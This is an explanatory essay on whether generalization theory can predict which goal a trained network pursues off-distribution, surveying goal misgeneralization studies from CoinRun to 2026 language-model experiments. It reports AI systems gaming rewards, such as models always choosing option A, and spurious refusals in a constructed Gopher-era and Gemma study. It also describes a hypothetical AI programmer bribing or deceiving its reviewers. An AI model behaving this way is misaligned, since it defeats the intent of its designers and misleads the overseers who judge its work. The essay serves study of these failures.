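# Can deep learning generalization theory predict how learned goals extend beyond the training distribution?

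## What does it mean to predict which goal a network has learned?

Deep learning generalization theory is the mathematical study of why large neural networks fitted to one set of examples also do well on others. It is harder to know whether this theory can predict what goal a network will pursue once its surroundings change.

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that researchers use to test learning systems. The player starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play a version in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Both getting the coin and going right are goals that fit this training. A player with either goal runs to the same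 spot and earns the same 10 points, so the score doesn't reveal which goal the network has learned. Only moving the coin distinguishes them, and when the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. In supervised learning, the usual method for tasks like labelling photographs, each example comes with a correct answer, and the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Stochastic gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it takes a few random examples, works out which slight change to each weight would reduce the loss on them, and makes that change. In reinforcement learning, the method used to train the CoinRun player, the network isn't given correct answers. It acts in an environment and receives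 a reward that scores what happens, and training shifts the weights toward actions that brought more reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions based on observations is the agent's policy.

The training distribution is the set of situations that can occur in training, along with how often each one occurs. For this CoinRun agent, it consists of levels with many layouts, all with the coin at the right. Anything unlike these levels is off-distribution, including a level with the coin in the middle, even though a human player would hardly see it as a different kind of level.

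### Three separate questions

The word "generalization" covers three questions here, and an answer to one can easily pass for an answer to another.

Most generalization theory tries to explain why a network makes few errors on new data of the same kind as its training data. It mainly studies the gap between a network's error on the training examples and its error on fresh examples from the same distribution. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) summarises the classical result that a method choosing from a small set of functions will probably do about as well on fresh data as it did in training, though it may do badly on both if no function in the set fits. If a theory of this kind worked perfectly for CoinRun, it would predict that the agent will score well on new levels with the coin at the right. That prediction would hold whether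 the agent had learned to seek the coin or to go right.

Predicting which goal a network has learned means predicting what it does on inputs unlike the training data. A full prediction would be a function from those inputs to behavior. For example, given a game level with the coin in the middle, it would return the sequence of moves the agent makes. A small gap between training error and test error does not determine that sequence.

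A network's goal can mean a description of its behaviour. "It goes right" summarises a network's moves on thousands of levels and also predicts its moves on levels nobody has built yet. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say explicitly in *Goal Misgeneralization* that their definition does not require the network to represent the goal internally or to have any desire to pursue it. Deciding when such a description is warranted is a separate problem.

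The last two questions are the relevant ones for learned goals, and both are open. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) define the task as predicting an agent's off-distribution behaviour from its training history, and write that the field still lacks a principled understanding of it.

### Underspecification

CoinRun is ambiguous because it is underspecified, meaning that many different solutions fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) documented underspecification across a wide range of systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. One of their clearest examples is a textbook epidemic model that contains no neural network. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an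 outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine the growth rate but not β and D separately. For example, a β of 0.5 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.4 per day, and so does a β of 0.6 with a D of 5. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data and obtained pairs that matched the data equally well but forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair they obtained depended on the initial value of D in the fitting procedure.

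They found the same thing in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, on labelled photographs from ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training. On ordinary held-out photographs the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The effect varied with the type of damage, and for altered brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on clean photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. A larger network with far more prior training showed a similar pattern.

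This 2020 result is about classifiers, and a classifier that does worse on blurry pictures has not acquired a strange goal. But the same logic applies to goals, because networks with equal training scores can differ in ways that appear only outside training. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) connects this point to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. It argues that the weight settings with low loss may include some that solve the training task in qualitatively different ways, and that testing on familiar data will not tell them apart.

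D'Amour and colleagues also separate underspecification from a related problem, in which the training data favour the wrong solution. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors judged cancerous. Those marks may reflect knowledge that is not visible in the photograph, in which case the most accurate classifier on that data has to use them. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that went for the coin would have lost no reward in training.

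### Why the data cannot break the tie

The no-free-lunch theorem uses a counting argument to show how little the data determine on their own. Ebtekar and colleagues give a simple version. If a function assigns one of *k* possible outputs to each of *n* possible inputs, and we have observed its outputs for *m* of them, each of the remaining *n* − *m* inputs could still have any output. So *k*<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> functions fit the observations. For any one unseen input, exactly *k*<sup>*n*−*m*−1</sup> of those functions give each possible output, so counting them doesn't favor one output over another.

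Their worked example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict where it sends 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, with the same number, about 15 quintillion, giving each possible answer. Nearly everyone guesses 0, from the rule *f*(*x*) = *x*. But the rule *f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), with remainders taken after division by 19, also fits the observations exactly, and it sends 0 to 9.

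The first rule can't be preferred on the grounds that it belongs to a smaller family of functions, and so is less likely to fit by accident. It is one of 361 straight lines in this setting, and the second rule is one of 361 functions of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*. Past experience with other problems doesn't remove the difficulty either, because learning from earlier problems which functions to expect is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it.

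So anyone who answers 0 is using a preference that didn't come from the data. In a learning method, that preference is called the inductive bias, which is whatever makes the method choose one solution over others that fit the data equally well. A neural network's inductive bias can come from its architecture, initial weights, optimizer or earlier rounds of training.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from functions to goals. They define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies in every situation that training covers. They then consider a training method that may return any agent whose behaviour in training is optimal. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, the method may return an agent that pursues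 the wrong goal. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, since the wrong-goal agent also behaves optimally in training. The result does not give the probability of this outcome, and it assumes the method has no bias among agents that do equally well in training. Gradient descent on a real network very likely favours some of these agents over others, and predicting the learned goal would require a theory of which ones it favours.

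### What the no-free-lunch argument does not show

The even split does not show that learning is hopeless. It comes from treating all functions as equally likely, and there is no reason to think they are. Lattimore and Hutter point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that, on the same assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies.

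Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that the real datasets they examined in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* compress well. Almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random from the space of possible datasets are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the data can reproduce them. The paper also reports that neural networks favor simple patterns, in some cases before any training. They argue that this bias happens to match the structure of the world, which would explain why the same few designs work on so many problems.

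The argument also does not rule out justified learning methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, observe that it treats learning algorithms as taking only data as input. Many standard algorithms also take a model as input, which makes their bias explicit, and they provably do as well as possible relative to that model.

For learned goals, the most important limit of no-free-lunch theorems is that they concern the existence of whole learning problems on which a given method does badly. Goldblum and colleagues note that this is distinct from a method that learns its problem well and then fails on unusual inputs. The theorems are therefore not evidence that a particular agent will go right instead of getting the coin. They do imply that a prediction either way has to rest on a claim about inductive bias. "Networks prefer the simpler goal"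 is such a claim, but it is incomplete because simplicity depends on the language of description. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any set of prior preferences can be written as a preference for short descriptions in some code.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a network trained with a correct signal behaves competently off-distribution but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The unintended goal, here "go right", is a proxy goal, meaning that it earns the same or nearly the same reward as the intended goal during training. A distinguishing test is an environment in which the candidate goals require different behaviour, such as a level with the coin in the middle. Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues extended the definition to any learning system and added the condition that the system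 must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

The definition excludes failures of competence and failures caused by a faulty reward. An agent that meets unfamiliar scenery and walks into the first obstacle has lost its competence, so its failure is little evidence about its goal. If the designers had rewarded the agent for distance travelled to the right, an agent that ran past the coin would be doing what they rewarded, and the mistake would be theirs. Langosco and colleagues distinguish faulty rewards from misgeneralized goals by the agent's score on its training reward. An agent exploiting a faulty reward scores highly on it, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on it in the new environment.

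They name two preconditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended reward in training and diverge from it later. Almost any realistic task meets both, so the preconditions don't help much in predicting which goal the agent learns. They write that this depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, and they expect the agent to learn a proxy when it uses simpler features or yields reward more often than the intended goal. Shah and colleagues also say that their framework does not predict in advance whether training will produce the intended goal or the unintended one, and they suggest that a better understanding of inductive bias might make this possible.

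An agent that loses its skills outside the training distribution can cause accidents, but one that keeps them while pursuing the wrong goal can cause harm that requires skill. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI programmer whose training rewards code changes that human reviewers approve. The goals "write useful changes" and "get people to click the approve button" lead to the same behavior as long as useful changes are the best way to get clicks, but they diverge once the system can bribe or deceive the reviewers. Shah and colleagues call the story implausible in its details, but say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. Tests that resemble the training data would not reveal the difference, so it would be useful to predict beforehand which goal the system has learned.

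### Four families of theory

Four lines of research describe the inductive bias of neural networks in enough detail to be candidates for making that prediction.

According to work on simplicity bias, networks tend to learn functions with short descriptions or to rely on the simplest cue that is sufficient for the task. Research on implicit regularization studies how the optimizer can favour some solutions that fit the training data over others, even without an explicit penalty. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which gradient descent, starting with the trainable weights at zero, finds the fitting solution whose weights are smallest overall. Kernel theory approximates very wide networks by a fixed function, the kernel, that scores how similar two inputs are. These scores determine how the network extends from training examples to new inputs.

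Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures a solution's complexity by the shape of the loss around it. It predicts that when data is limited, learning can favour a simpler solution over a more accurate one, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues regard as a danger for alignment. Most of its results so far concern Bayesian inference, an idealised form of learning that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the network's weights, and it is still uncertain how far they apply to stochastic gradient descent.

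## What have experiments on goal misgeneralization found?

Most experiments on goal misgeneralization follow the design of the CoinRun study. They train a model in situations where different goals lead to the same behavior, then test it in situations where those goals lead to different behavior. A theory of inductive bias has to predict which goal the model learns, how often it learns that goal, and what makes it learn a different one.

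### Coins, mazes and keys

Langosco and colleagues normally trained each CoinRun agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, using proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

They then trained a series of agents, each with a larger share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Randomizing just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin, and larger shares helped more. Even 2% could be many levels, about 2,000 if these agents also trained on 100,000.

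Even the agent that never saw a displaced coin in training missed the coin less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated it would if it ignored the coin, so "it goes right" does not quite describe its behavior completely. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm, a network with memory and ten random seeds. Their agents also learned to go right, and they earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they were hitting it by accident. Varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agents pursue coins anywhere.

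The proxy was harder to remove in a maze task than in CoinRun. When the cheese always sat in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. When it could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, they still used location as a guide until that region became quite large. Most levels in this second setup separate the two goals a little, whereas 2% of the CoinRun levels separated them widely. The environments differ too much for a clean comparison, but how far the data separate the goals probably matters, as well as how much of the data separates them.

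In a second maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line was placed at random, so the agent could not rely on its position, but seeking a line and seeking something yellow earned the same reward. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues put a red line and a yellow gem in the same maze. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach it.

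In their last environment, Keys and Chests, the proxy goal of collecting keys never exactly matched the intended goal of opening chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth having. In test levels, where the ratio was reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because it comes across them more often than it earns a reward, which makes them easier to learn from.

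A re-implementation in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked that agents with low scores in this environment had not just become incompetent. The test levels had at most three reachable chests, so the researchers took an agent carrying more than three keys to be over-collecting. The number of keys carried tracked the loss of reward, which fits goal misgeneralization. They also found the proxy goal hard to define, because "collect keys and occasionally open a chest" describes the behaviour well but is barely a goal.

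### Two proxies from one training run

Proximal policy optimization trains an actor, which chooses the moves, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic had learned different proxies.

The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. That could mean the critic valued the end wall, or being far to the right. To find out what the actor was doing, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but this one passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before it.

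So "go right" describes the actor and "get to the wall" describes the critic. Both descriptions fitted the agent's moves equally well before the test with the permeable wall, which shows how much the name we give a proxy depends on the tests we have run.

### Longer episodes, a bad guide and a language model

In Monster Gridworld, one of the cases that Shah and colleagues collected, training and testing differed in episode length rather than in the position of an object. An agent on a 14-by-14 grid gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but each one destroys a monster on contact. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around, so "always collect shields" did about as well as "collect shields while there are monsters". In the 200-step test episodes, agents often destroyed every monster, and those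 trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

The agents' behaviour was between the two goals. They took fewer shields and more apples than a pure shield collector would, but more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Training on 100 steps was enough to eliminate the problem. Shah and colleagues trained ten seeds for each episode length but discarded the best and worst, so their averages are weak evidence of how often unusual agents occur.

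Shah and colleagues next tested an existing agent that was not designed to fail. Researchers had trained it to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, often alongside an expert bot that knew the order. As long as the bot is right, following it produces the same path as finding the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The trained agent's inputs included its past rewards, so it had evidence at every step that something was wrong.

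The third case involves no reinforcement learning or new training. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 2021 language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues. In each one, the computer asks a person for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. The samples fit both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask something before answering". Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?", even though the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known. Since no weights changed, a theory about how gradient descent picks among solutions would have to cover the model's original training to explain this result.

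### A preference for yellow, traced to a colour channel

In the yellow gem result, agents seem to prefer colour to shape, possibly because they can read colour directly from the pixels but have to work out shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined this result more closely by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them on more than 10 million episodes.

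The original test had flaws. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent gets it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the red line about half the time and the yellow gem only about 20% of the time, so the agent often had no line to choose. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line used in training. The 89% figure is therefore rather weak evidence about whether the agent prefers colour or shape.

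The researchers built a simpler maze, always 5 by 5, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours that were always visible. A training run took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to repeat the run 100 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the levels that the agent trains on. Each agent played the same 1,000 unseen levels. Competent agents needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of levels as a full preference.

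Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study, although several equally competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had learned to seek yellow, the new colour should not have mattered, because neither line is yellow.

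The explanation is that the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by using the red grid, the green grid or both, and nothing in training favours one over the others. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem, the only object it detects. A human observer would say that it cares more about colour than shape.

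Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds and making each one choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the channel explanation is right, the agents that favour green over red should be the ones that favour the yellow gem over the red line, and they mostly were. In a regression, an agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line (*R*² = 0.56).

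That is a lot, but less than the researchers expected. The explanation is also incomplete. A yellow gem appears in the red channel just as a red line does, so an agent that uses only that channel should not prefer the line. Agents that do prefer it must be using something else, perhaps shape. One agent chose the green line over the red line and the red line over the yellow gem, and the researchers guess that it had learned both shape and colour.

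The background, which has nothing to do with the reward, also affected which goal the agents seemed to have. With the game's usual textures, which are unevenly spread over the three grids, red and green lines gave quite different results. On a black background the results were much more alike. On grey, where every line is visible in all three grids, the difference disappeared, but far more agents lost competence.

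The study's main limitation, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge, is that a 5-by-5 maze may be too uniform to teach an agent anything as general as "shape". They still expect agents trained on richer images to show a real preference between colour and shape.

### One agent in 500

An average over seeds hides the agents that differ from the rest. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. The line is visible in all three grids, so there are even more ways to solve the task. They gave each agent 11 choices between two objects and ran each choice on 1,000 levels.

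Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another markedly preferred purple lines and did worse than random movement whenever both lines appeared in a single channel. In a separate group trained to reach a red line, one agent competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was green.

Anyone who tests 512 agents on this many measures will find some odd ones, and the researchers attributed one of their own findings to statistical noise. But an agent that shows a strong preference over 1,000 levels does have that preference. It remains uncertain how common such agents are. If one seed in 500 produces a given behaviour, a study with ten seeds has about a 2% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take roughly 1,500 seeds, which nobody can afford for a large language model.

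The seed results also change how to read the 89% figure for the yellow gem. That figure is a frequency over episodes, so it measures how consistently an agent behaves. The frequency over seeds measures how likely training is to produce an agent of that kind. If every agent went to the gem half the time, the average would be the same as if half the agents always went there and the others never did, but explaining the two cases would require different theories.

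### Language models in 2026

The early experiments used small game-playing networks, except for the Gopher example. In 2026 several groups ran comparable tests on language models, one of which is close to a text version of CoinRun. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A, so every reward was accurate, but solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. To distinguish the two, the paper tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

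Many models learned to choose A when the correct answer was always A during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, got about 67% right and chose A 33% of the time after training on shuffled options. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, the rate expected from guessing. Llama 3.1-8B behaved similarly, choosing A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model has 8 billion parameters and still learned to choose A. The results also varied across the three seeds.

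Some of the models that collapsed could still do the mathematics. Often their written reasoning reached the right number, but they chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of such answers was 66% when judged by a language model, but 19% when measured by a simple check of the final number in the reasoning. The effect clearly happens, but these estimates are so far apart that it's hard to say how common it is.

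Mishra and colleagues then continued training for 200 steps with shuffled options to see whether the habit would go away. Only some models recovered on mathematics, and recovery there did not guarantee recovery elsewhere. On 50 general-knowledge questions, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time, no less than before the extra training. The sample is small, but the result suggests that data separating the goals in one domain may not separate them in another.

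Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied language-model agents that can search the web or run Python code. They trained the agents on 500 factual questions, which call for search, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for code, and attached an irrelevant cue to every question of one type. When the factual questions carry the cue, "search when the question is factual" and "search when the cue is there" lead to the same behavior throughout training. To distinguish the two rules, the researchers tested the agents on mathematics problems with the search cue attached. The table shows how much the cue raised the share of problems on which the agent searched, in percentage points.

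| Cue attached to factual questions in training | Rise on the kind of problems used in training | Rise on GSM8K, a set of school problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tag resembling a web index entry | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| An instruction to put the answer between answer tags | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| A tag reading "REFERENCE" | 7.7 | 20.1 |

The instruction about answer tags had the largest effect on one set of problems and the smallest on the other, so even the ranking of the cues depends on the problems used for testing. In the opposite direction, cues suggesting code that came with the mathematics problems had little effect on how often agents ran Python for factual questions.

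Yang and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to competence. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed flat, so the agents had learned to use search but not code. To check whether the code cues were simply weaker, the researchers swapped the cues. Search cues attached to mathematics problems produced no shortcut, and code cues attached to factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points. A shortcut therefore seemed to need a tool that the agent had learned to use, and it was much stronger when the cue's meaning suited the tool. Whether this counts as a goal is debatable, because an unneeded search often leaves the answer correct and carries no penalty.

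In both studies, the researchers planted the correlation. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, instead looked for correlations that developers had accidentally left in their own data. Developers combine many separate datasets for the last stage of a model's training, and each has incidental patterns of format and phrasing. Murray and colleagues found that frontier models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1, behaved in miscalibrated ways, such as rejecting true facts when a question arrived in a particular format, and attributed this behavior to such patterns. They also built a tool to trace these failures back to particular training data. The study is larger in scale than the game experiments, but the tracing begins only after someone has found a failure.

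In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained competing policies into Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. The model learned to answer questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered correctly when a question was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. Reinforcement learning on label A alone then raised accuracy on label A from 0.40 to 0.63 and lowered accuracy on label B from 0.40 to zero, averaged over five seeds. The model could still answer the questions, but it had adopted Alice's policy of refusing them under label B.

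Their analysis of this setup is one of the few statements about which of several tied policies will win. Suppose that a model's behaviour is a mixture of fixed policies, that policy *i* has weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> and average training reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, and that training adjusts only the weights, through the usual softmax formula. If *R* is the average reward of the whole mixture, two policies that tie for the highest reward *r** change relative to each other at the rate

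d/d*t* log(*w*<sub>1</sub>/*w*<sub>2</sub>) = (*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>)(*r** − *R*).

While worse policies still lower the average reward *R*, the tied policies' reward *r** is above it, and whichever tied policy started with more weight gains more weight relative to the other. Once only tied policies are left, *r** − *R* is zero and the ratio of their weights stops changing. The policy that the model already favoured therefore ends up with more weight, but the other may remain in the mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues say that their construction may not resemble natural failures. It also assumes a list of the candidate policies and their starting weights, which is missing in the other cases.

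### What a theory would have to reproduce

The rule that the simpler proxy wins would leave most of these results unexplained. For the yellow line experiments, a theory would have to predict which goal agents learn for a given architecture, algorithm and set of levels. It would also have to predict how those goals are distributed across seeds, because otherwise identical training runs produced agents with opposite preferences. If one agent in 500 does something unusual, a theory that predicts only the typical agent would miss the case that matters most for safety.

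The theory would also have to predict how much data distinguishing the intended goal from the proxy is needed to reverse the outcome. For CoinRun, this means predicting, before the experiment is run, the effect of displacing the coin in 2% of training levels. For the corner maze, the theory would have to predict how large the region where the cheese appears in training must be, and for the language models, whether a correction in mathematics carries over to general knowledge.

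The theory would also need to work with the inputs the network receives. "Colour" and "shape" are natural categories for people, but the maze agents received three grids of numbers, and both the choice of grid and the background texture affected the result. A simplicity measure defined over human categories would have compared the wrong candidates.

Researchers have mostly explained these results after seeing them. Langosco and colleagues have a general expectation about simpler or more frequent proxies, but it doesn't determine whether a yellow gem or a red line is the simpler target. They inferred that "go right" was easier to learn from the fact that the agents learned it. Yang and colleagues did better. They formed their competence explanation to fit an asymmetry they had already seen, but they then tested it by swapping the cues, which could have contradicted it and did not.

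Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralization beforehand, because the target appeared only in the red channel and the agents had no arbitrary choice of channel to make. But when given a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers write that they do not know how to explain this. In a 2026 maze study, Brown and Young try to predict preferences more systematically by modeling them from an agent's training history.

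## When does predicting behaviour amount to predicting a goal?

In these experiments, researchers inferred an agent's goal by watching it move. Generalization theory deals with functions from inputs to outputs. A perfect prediction of a CoinRun agent would give its move for every possible screen, but it would not include the goal "go right". A goal is a description under which many outputs make sense together. For example, jumping over an obstacle and waiting for an enemy to pass both make sense if the agent is trying to get further right. Someone therefore has to choose a description to infer a goal from the agent's moves. Predicting moves from that goal also requires an assumption about how competently the agent pursues it.

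### One policy, many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that an agent's behaviour would maximize. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified a key difficulty, which they called degeneracy, in that a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because all policies are equally good under it. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones, which is also an inductive bias, but one that comes from the observer rather than the agent.

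A row of four squares is enough to show the problem. The agent can step left or right, a coin lies in square 4, and the episode ends when the agent gets there. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. Stepping left from square 1 leaves the agent where it is and earns nothing. "Always step right" is the best policy for all three of these rewards:

| Move | Reward for reaching the coin | Reward for reaching the last square | Reshaped coin reward |
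| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 to 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

In the reshaped reward, the bonus for entering square 2 and the penalty for leaving it cancel, even though they make the agent look fond of that square. The agent has to leave on its next move, and a penalty of 10 one step later is worth 9 now, the same as the bonus.

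The general method, called potential shaping, assigns any number Φ(*s*) to each square *s*, with zero for the final square. It then adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount. In this example, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for square 2 and zero elsewhere. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the full set of rewards that have the same optimal policies. For our row, we get this set by giving squares 1 to 3 any values. These values determine the rewards for the three steps right, while the rewards for the three steps left can be anything below a certain limit. The set is larger if we see only the agent's path and not its whole policy. An agent that starts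 in square 3 never visits squares 1 and 2, so we learn almost nothing from its path about the rewards there.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The coin reward and its reshaped version lead to the same moves wherever the coin lies. But the coin reward and the last-square reward lead to different moves when the coin is in square 1 and the agent starts in square 2. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh call ambiguity representational if it never affects behaviour and experimental if a new situation can expose it. Langosco and colleagues trace goal misgeneralization to the experimental kind.

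Changing how the world responds to actions can reveal more differences between rewards that fit the same training behaviour. Suppose a reward can depend on where a move lands. On a firm floor, a step right from square 3 always lands in square 4, so a reward of 1,000 for stepping right from square 3 and landing in square 2 would have no effect. On a slippery floor, where that landing is possible, the same reward could dominate the agent's choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose consequences differ between training and deployment, and for any value we choose, some reward fits the training behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected value in deployment. The proof needs rewards that depend on the landing square, so it does not carry over to simpler reward functions. They also note that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned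 reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. They are writing about programs that infer rewards from data, but someone inferring a network's goal from its training behaviour is in the same position.

Better evidence narrows the set of goals that fit an agent's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study what we can learn by watching an agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. Imperfect agents can also be more informative than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. We can work out how much worse it rates each alternative from how often it chooses it, which we can't do with a flawless agent. But this helps only if we know that its mistakes follow this pattern.

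### When the agent may also be irrational

If we don't know how an agent makes mistakes, many more goals fit its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into policies. We observe only the policy *p*(*R*). They prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner, because the planner could ignore the reward and always return the observed policy.

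An agent that goes to the coin wherever it lies may want the coin and plan well. It may instead want to avoid the coin and plan exactly backwards, always picking the worst move for its own purposes. Or it may want nothing and have a habit of walking to coins. The agent would make the same moves under all three explanations on every possible layout, so no test of its behaviour can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring shorter descriptions doesn't distinguish them either, because reversing both the reward and the planner hardly changes the combined length of their descriptions.

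Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people, whose errors are systematic, can read each other's preferences only because they share assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. We have some extra evidence about a trained network, because we know that training favoured actions that earned reward. This makes the backwards planner implausible, but it does not settle less extreme cases. For example, some Monster Gridworld agents collected too many shields, though fewer than a pure shield collector would. Their moves could have come from pursuing shields badly or from pursuing some mixture of shields and apples well.

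### Making the attribution precise

Several researchers have tried to define when a system has a goal. Most start with a model of how an agent pursues goals, then check whether some goal predicts the system's behaviour better than an explanation without a goal.

Langosco and colleagues compare "agents" with "devices", an approach they take from Laurent Orseau and colleagues. An agent pursues some reward *R*, and a device follows some fixed rule *d* without a goal. Each hypothesis gives a probability to an observed path τ, averaged over the possible rewards or rules using prior weights η:

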